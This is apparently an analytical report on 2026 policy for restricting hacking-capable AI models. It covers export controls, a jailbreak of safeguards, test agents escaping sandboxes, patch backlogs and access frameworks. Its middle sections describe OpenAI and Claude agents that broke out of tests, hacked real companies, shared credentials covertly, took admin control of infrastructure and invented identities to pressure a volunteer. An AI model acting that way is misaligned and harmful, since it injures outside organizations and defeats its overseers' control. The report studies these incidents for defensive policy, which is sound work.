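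That is hard to reconcile with restricted access as Anthropic runs it, because a company that hosts a model can tighten the classifiers at any time. An agency that wanted to prevent this would presumably need a copy of the model on computers it controls, which would be one more copy to protect from theft. Hospitals and other civilian defenders have no comparable guarantee, because Anthropic may narrow or withdraw their access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

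*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) argued in August that access was still the unsolved problem. Attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or whatever else works, while American defenders must go through authorization, procurement and audits. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI planning software to the military, and declared a commercial interest in the access rules. The article concedes the main objection, that an intruder can steal a verified defender's credentials.

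### The suspension of June 2026

Researchers at Amazon found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday 12 June, three days after their release. Export controls usually limit what a company may send abroad, but this order barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

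*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific leading AI model. Anthropic said at the time that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that chief executive Dario Amodei resisted.

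The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it for defense. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A hospital that had Mythos 5 on 12 June would have lost it for at least two weeks, even if it had enrolled carefully. A foreign hospital would have waited longer than the first American organizations.

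Anthropic spent the two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If those tests are right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers, and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards.

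Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the company had reviewed the evidence with Amazon, which found the jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

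Government officials could not have known on 12 June how the other models would perform, since running the comparison takes time. But they could have asked for the comparison before cutting off the vetted users of Mythos 5, because those users already had looser safeguards and did not need a jailbreak.

To settle the matter, Anthropic added a classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 block more ordinary coding, and weaker models would still do the same work as the technique.

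The government also set conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

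The government also intervened with OpenAI. At the government's request, the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Forlini reports that the restriction was to last until OpenAI could offer assurances that its cyber safeguards were robust. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

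An organization that relies on a restricted model needs a substitute ready, even if it has approval to use the restricted one. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls such a model, directly or through another supplier, and to check that any replacement meets their security and legal requirements. A hospital's substitute could be a weaker commercial model or an open-weight model running on its own machines.

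### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The next dispute concerned models the companies had not yet released to anyone outside. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

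*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected. They had not broken widely used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

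On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover internal models as well as commercial ones, so they may limit even what the developers' own staff can do.

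Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but each new finding is also one more thing that could be stolen. Continuing the research while restricting access to the findings is a compromise that works only if the companies can keep the findings secure.

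VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. The June order had said it did not create any mandatory licensing. If the report is right, officials have in practice had a say over some releases, and outside defenders cannot know which models they might otherwise have had.

In this case, though, defenders need to replace the vulnerable encryption, which they can do without the restricted capability. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. A hospital can start the same work without access to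 the models or the findings.

The secrecy makes it harder to decide how urgently to act. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts struggling to judge the threat. On the day of its call, the NSA also said, along with two other government offices, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. He advised treating anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography as potentially at risk (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Those two methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments, so the advice does little to help a hospital choose which systems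 to replace first.

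## How have the restrictions on these models failed?

Anthropic and OpenAI each lost control of a restricted capability at least once in 2026. In April, an unauthorized group was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In July, OpenAI discovered that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found similar incidents in its own records. None of these incidents required a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported in June, because the models were running without classifiers that block hacking.

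### Unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that it would restrict access, and had used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that leaked information about the company's practices helped the group guess where to find the model.

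The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg based that account on an unnamed source and documents, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* adds that the company had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, so it is unclear how the access ended or what the company changed in response.

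David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 95%. With 75 people, the most Anthropic now allows per organization in its Red Team tier, the chance is about 7%.

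A program on the scale Anthropic plans can't stay that small, so the developer has to find and close misused accounts quickly. In this case, the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. A contractor's misuse of access is weak evidence for Lindner's further inference that China must already have breached the model. As far as anyone has reported, the group could only send requests to the model and never had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

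### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The intruder at Hugging Face was a group of agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had left its public safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities.

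The agents worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software, then looked for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and used other people's accounts on four outside services.

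Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it had to rebuild machines and replace passwords and keys.

Part of the cause was a test that included tasks the agents could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 22% of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had improvised a message board inside the software service, where they shared passwords and methods.

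OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, and they let it continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next escape began a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

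Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, asked the company the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, after a new alert, when its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and running the research model. It moved the weights to restricted storage, cut back the connections between its test systems and the internet, and extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

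### Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The review had missed a set of transcripts, which yielded a fourth incident in August. Muncaster (2026) reported it on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to read, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

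All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target | Stolen passwords and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records |
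| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour | 15 systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, until the model stopped by itself |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's first assessment ranks it no worse than the others |

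The fourth incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic disclosed the first three, it had made contact with two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, since the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5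 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. A new classifier blocks attempts to break out of a test before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check that it is blocked before each test, confirm that every task is solvable, and tell the model exactly what it may attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

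The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in late July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with the developers' classifiers switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

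The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem. The institute now requires a specific justification for giving a test internet access. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later judged its model's behaviour severe.

### Would the public safeguards have stopped the models?

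OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In early experiments, running the models with the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product also cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents.

The fourth incident is harder to explain this way. As Anthropic noted when it launched Fable 5, Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block hacking, so the public version of that model would not have had them either. The earliest of the other incidents dates from April, two months before Fable 5 and its classifiers launched.

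For the rest, the developers' claim is plausible but offers little protection in practice. ExploitGym's tasks require working exploits. An effective classifier would have stopped the test long before any agent left the sandbox, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about what the models could do. A developer has to switch off the classifiers to find out how dangerous a model is before deciding how much to restrict it.

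A capability that is blocked for the public can therefore be fully active inside the laboratory, often in a stronger model than any customer can use. Keeping the research model off the market did not protect Hugging Face. A developer's staff, its outside testers and the approved customers of a trusted access program can all run a model without its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in August that partners, like testers, use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and said it was preparing similar precautions for them. A hospital's red team that lets such a model work unattended would need to isolate its test just as carefully.

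### Stolen weights

A developer can cut off someone who misuses an account, but not a thief who has copied the weights. None of the incidents above is known to have involved stolen weights, but Anthropic says the risk has grown since it developed Mythos-class models, which are worth the effort of a well-resourced attacker. Anthropic also now has to consider that a model might break out of the company's systems on its own. This is a realistic concern, because on 19 July some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's own research infrastructure.

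Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which would make it harder to move a very large file out unnoticed. It reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new features during the work. The company gives no figures for how many accounts still have access, so outsiders can't judge how difficult a theft would now be.

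Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that, after an outside test in October, a startup called Cathedral said its agents had exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT data, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek. Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or model weights.

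If that is right, the separation between office systems and the weights held. But the agents got into the office systems in less than half a day, and the messages and personnel records there could help a patient attacker identify the employees who have access to the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without breaking in, by sending the model large numbers of requests and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worries that the copies could spread near-frontier abilities without suitable safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop these attempts, since a cheap copy takes customers.

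Attempts to copy the model are probably hard for Fable 5's classifier to detect, because a single request from a copyist can look exactly like a programmer's. The useful evidence is presumably in the pattern across many requests, but a careful copyist could spread those requests over many accounts.

It is also unclear how much of a blocked capability distillation can transfer. If the classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering virology questions, a developer copying the model gets no virology answers, and Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fresh model trained on such outputs would learn little virology. But the developer can still collect any amount of excellent ordinary code, and Moonshot's comparison of its two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that most of a model's gain in exploit-writing can come from training unrelated to security. A model that copies Fable 5's programming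 skill might therefore become fairly good at hacking even if its developer never collected any exploits from Fable 5.

### Which failures would removal have prevented?

The middle column of this table describes a hypothetical case in which the developer had removed hacking skill from every copy of the model, including those in its own lab.

| Failure | With the skill removed | With better security or isolation |
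|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview | Same access, but much less to misuse | Probably prevented |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| Four Claude incidents | Perhaps prevented in part | Prevented, according to Anthropic |
| UK institute's incident | Perhaps prevented in part | Prevented by closing internet access |
| Theft of weights | Theft still possible, but the skill is missing | Less likely |
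| Distillation | Less to copy | Little effect, since a paying customer can do it |

The break-in at Hugging Face depended on finding and exploiting unknown flaws, the kind of skill a developer would most want to remove. The Claude models mostly used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, that take little more than ordinary programming. A model could probably still use them after its developer had removed everything specific to exploit-writing. Inventing identities to deceive a volunteer takes no hacking skill. In those cases isolation was a more reliable remedy than removing skills, and Anthropic believes that sealing off the tests as intended would have prevented all four of its incidents.

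Isolation is harder than it sounds, though. Anthropic's tests had a way out that nobody had checked, and OpenAI's models got through a barrier the company had built. The clearest protection for Hugging Face would have been for OpenAI to decide on 5 July not to restart the tests until it understood what the agents had been doing.

The table's assumption also favors removal. Most removal proposals keep a complete version for approved users, and the developer would have to test that version at full strength. The July incidents could therefore have happened even if the developer had removed the capability from the public model. A developer that kept no complete version would still need to check how easily retraining restores the capability. That check involves retraining the model until the capability returns, so the laboratory would again have a working copy that it needed to isolate.

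Removal has a clearer advantage against theft, because it limits what a thief gets even if every other defense fails. Removing laboratory know-how would probably delay a thief longer than removing knowledge of viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public. Nobody has yet shown a way to remove hacking ability that would leave a thief with much less of it than the original model had.

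## Does giving defenders early access justify keeping the capability?

Developers who keep a dangerous hacking capability usually argue that doing so gives defenders a head start. They expect other companies to soon build models that can hack just as well, so attackers would get the capability even if one careful developer removed it. Defenders who get it first have months to find and repair flaws before attackers have it, and they would lose that time if the developer removed it. Anthropic made this case for Project Glasswing in June 2026. OpenAI made a similar one in August, warning that the time left for defenders to prepare was shrinking.

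The argument for giving defenders early access can fail at any step. Defenders have no need to hurry if rivals are years behind, and if nobody repairs the flaws they find, the main result is a list that attackers could steal and use.

### How soon did rivals catch up?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

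Some critics thought a rival had already caught up with Anthropic. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a May post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. If so, Anthropic was withholding a capability much like one OpenAI already sold.

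*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI research organization Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges are wide and overlap. Epoch traced much of the disagreement about the gap between the models to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used and which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models.

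Most of these tests measure exploit-writing, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, the model found a single low-severity vulnerability, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

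A model exactly on Epoch's trend would have matched Mythos Preview at exploit-writing around November 2026. OpenAI probably matched it by September, when GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's rules. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model broadly but restricted some of its hacking abilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

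Open-weight models matter more to the argument, because anyone can strip their safeguards. By November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still good at writing exploits after Moonshot's cuts to its training. Moonshot ranked it below the leading closed models, so an open model that fully matches Mythos Preview may be some way off. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) mentions growing abuse of open-weight models with their guardrails removed.

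Anthropic's forecast therefore looks about right, though its closest competitor may have caught up a little sooner than predicted. Defenders in Glasswing had a head start of roughly half a year over anyone using a strong open model. That head start may have been much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

### What did defenders find in that time?

About 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

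Mozilla's figure is unusual because it counts repairs. In its update, Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but it did say that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

At first the partners also had to keep their findings inside the program, so everyone else benefited less. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule, so partners could share their findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, within the usual limits on responsible disclosure. Community and regional banks without access to the model received findings from large banks that had it.

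OpenAI later reported results from a stronger model in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The company's automated process searches the Linux kernel for flaws, checks that they are real, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and drafts patches. One run produced patches for 948 flaws, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges on the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploitable flaw. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the model first reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and then built working exploits for the 948. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 exploits with the same tools.

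A kernel developer still has to check each of those 948 proposed patches before it reaches anybody's computer. InternetUA reports that OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. GPT-6 Cyber also helped find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. Mozilla has begun distributing updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

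The Firefox result raises a doubt about the head-start argument. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, and about six months later another model found 81 more serious ones. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote in between. But if many were there all along, a head start with one model doesn't protect software against the next, so defenders need a new head start with each generation.

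### Why did repairs fall behind?

The best public record of repairs covers open-source software that Anthropic itself scanned. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, preserved some of the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
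| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, Anthropic's totals grew by about 21 reported flaws and about 3 patched flaws a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. It can also miss patches that projects release without announcing them. The company had also counted many duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says some totals fell in November because the company had stopped counting them.

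In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that it was still early. People who find a flaw customarily give the maintainer about 90 days before publishing the details, and most of that time remained. By November, the 90 days had passed for every report in the May column. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months.

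Most of the delay comes from work that people do by hand. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the model's findings. For each finding, a firm tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists and write a report that the maintainer can use. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed that 94% of those were real. False alarms were therefore a fairly small part of the problem, at least among the findings they reviewed, and the main problem was that there were too many findings for the number of people.

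Maintainers then have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. For a serious flaw, this took two weeks on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes Linux maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", although OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws it found.

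Poor severity ratings make this worse. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would spend time on many flaws that could have waited. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which will happen more often the longer findings sit in a queue.

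Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and was checking Anthropic's public ledger. For each finding, the ledger lists a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the company has changed them. Around the end of August, the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. The mismatch supports Schneier's complaint in June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that something about the data looked wrong. It hardly affects his other complaint, that almost nothing had been patched, because both numbers are tiny compared with the 26,153 findings Anthropic had by then.

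Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The customers did not have to persuade a volunteer maintainer or wait for one. They were also using Opus 4.7, a public model with far weaker hacking skills than Mythos Preview. This suggests that repair speed depended more on who owned the code than on the model's strength, though the two groups may have been fixing different kinds of flaw.

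Better models could still relieve the shortage of people. Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it, and Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a laboratory for testing a program with malformed inputs. Building it took less than a day instead of several weeks, and the model also filtered out weak candidates. But a maintainer who gets a machine-written patch for a stranger's bug report still has to decide whether to trust the patch.

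A patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Xiao and colleagues showed in tests how quickly a model can work back from a patch to the flaw it repairs. A wave of patches therefore makes organizations that update within days safer, but for a while it puts a hospital that takes months to update at greater risk.

### What would removal take away from defenders?

The last step of the argument overstates the case by claiming that removal leaves only the careful side without the capability. If rivals catch up, defenders can use the rivals' models too, as Hugging Face did in July when it investigated its break-in with an open-weight model from Z.AI. If rivals don't catch up, most attackers won't have the capability either. Removal does take away defenders' head start, which in 2026 was about half a year for exploit-writing.

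That half-year was useful. Mozilla's repairs alone protect a very large number of people, and Anthropic estimated that for most of its newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the value of early access depends on how much defenders repair before attackers get equally good models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a strong model can find, and defenders find 80 of them. If they fix 60 in time, an attacker with an equally good model can still find 40. If they fix only 10, the attacker can find 90, and a single flaw may be enough for an attack. The results for open-source software look more like the second case.

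The argument for giving defenders a head start supports keeping a complete version of the model for them to use, but not necessarily including the capability in the public model. A developer could give defenders the complete version and sell the public one without the capability, if removal worked well enough. Removal doesn't yet work well enough for hacking. That is a practical reason to rely on classifiers and vetting, but it has little to do with the head start.

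Defenders may not need the whole capability either. Public models already find many flaws, and Claude Security's customers fixed thousands with one. Exploit-writing, the skill that developers guard most closely, helps defenders mainly with verification. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real and that it matters, and OpenAI used this to narrow 1,724 kernel flaws to the 948 it knew to be exploitable. Defenders are short of capacity to check flaws, so this is probably the best reason to give them the restricted models. Verification is less useful to a maintainer who already has a long list of confirmed flaws and no time to fix them.

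### Frameworks for deciding who gets what

Before Mythos Preview existed, people were already working on differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The approach depends on the risk. For a capability that poses little risk, the developer promotes access, for instance by publishing the weights or paying for defenders to adopt it. For a riskier one, the developer manages access by checking identities and limiting what each group can do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few carefully chosen defenders. Glasswing began close to denial by default, and the lower tiers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current programs are managed access.

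Under differential access, the developer assesses the defender as well as the model, asking how securely an organization could use the capability and how many others depend on that organization. These considerations can conflict. Many people depend on a hospital, for example, but it may have two security staff and accounts that are easy to steal. Giving it the strongest model might do little good and some harm. The developer could instead run a simulated attack on the hospital's network and give the hospital a list of what to fix, without anyone there using the model.

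Even a policy of denial by default still allows some defenders access so that they have a head start on attackers. If attackers can steal a capability, build it themselves or download something similar, denying it to every defender means defenders will face attacks they have had no chance to rehearse. Differential access is therefore hard to reconcile with removing a capability from every copy of a model.

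Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more concerned with preventing misuse when they discussed restricted access in April 2025. Limiting a dangerous capability to vetted users reduces the number of people who can try to abuse it.

Both approaches leave the decision to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes giving it to regulators or national AI safety institutes, which would place every AI system in one of three tiers.

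| Tier | Meant for | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open, even to anonymous users | Public |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises | Public or restricted, depending on the model |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organizations with a legitimate need | Hosted by the developer, with every use recorded | Never public |

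A regulator would judge a system on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its purpose and safety record. It would then place the system in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A programming tutor that could also hack into a bank would belong in the top tier, even though its maker offers it to students. Toh and Jain also set a ceiling above the top tier, and they think nobody should build or deploy a system that exceeds it.

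This would make the present arrangements less arbitrary, for example by no longer leaving two companies to choose which of their competitors get a model. But it would work only if every capable developer took part. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols. Developers follow those protocols because their products would not connect otherwise. A company that wants to publish a strong model's weights has no such incentive to accept a tier that forbids publication. A single developer outside the scheme could put the capability within everyone's reach, and the argument for giving defenders a head start would then apply again to everyone inside it.

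### Where removal has a stronger case

The head-start argument works for hacking, to the extent that it does, because discovering a flaw shows the owner what to repair, and the owner can copy the repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Neither is true of biology. Discovering how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't show researchers how to protect people from it. Even when they know what to do, developing, testing, manufacturing and administering a vaccine takes time. The first Covid-19 vaccines received authorization almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. A half-year lead that is useful to Mozilla would be too short to get a vaccine through its trials.

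A method for making a pathogen more harmful may also stay useful to attackers for decades, whereas a flaw in Firefox loses most of its value to them once users have updated. So a program that paid biologists to search for such pathogen methods before attackers did, as Glasswing pays to search for software flaws, could easily leave the world worse off.

Removal is also more practical in biology, at least for facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost many such facts and little else.

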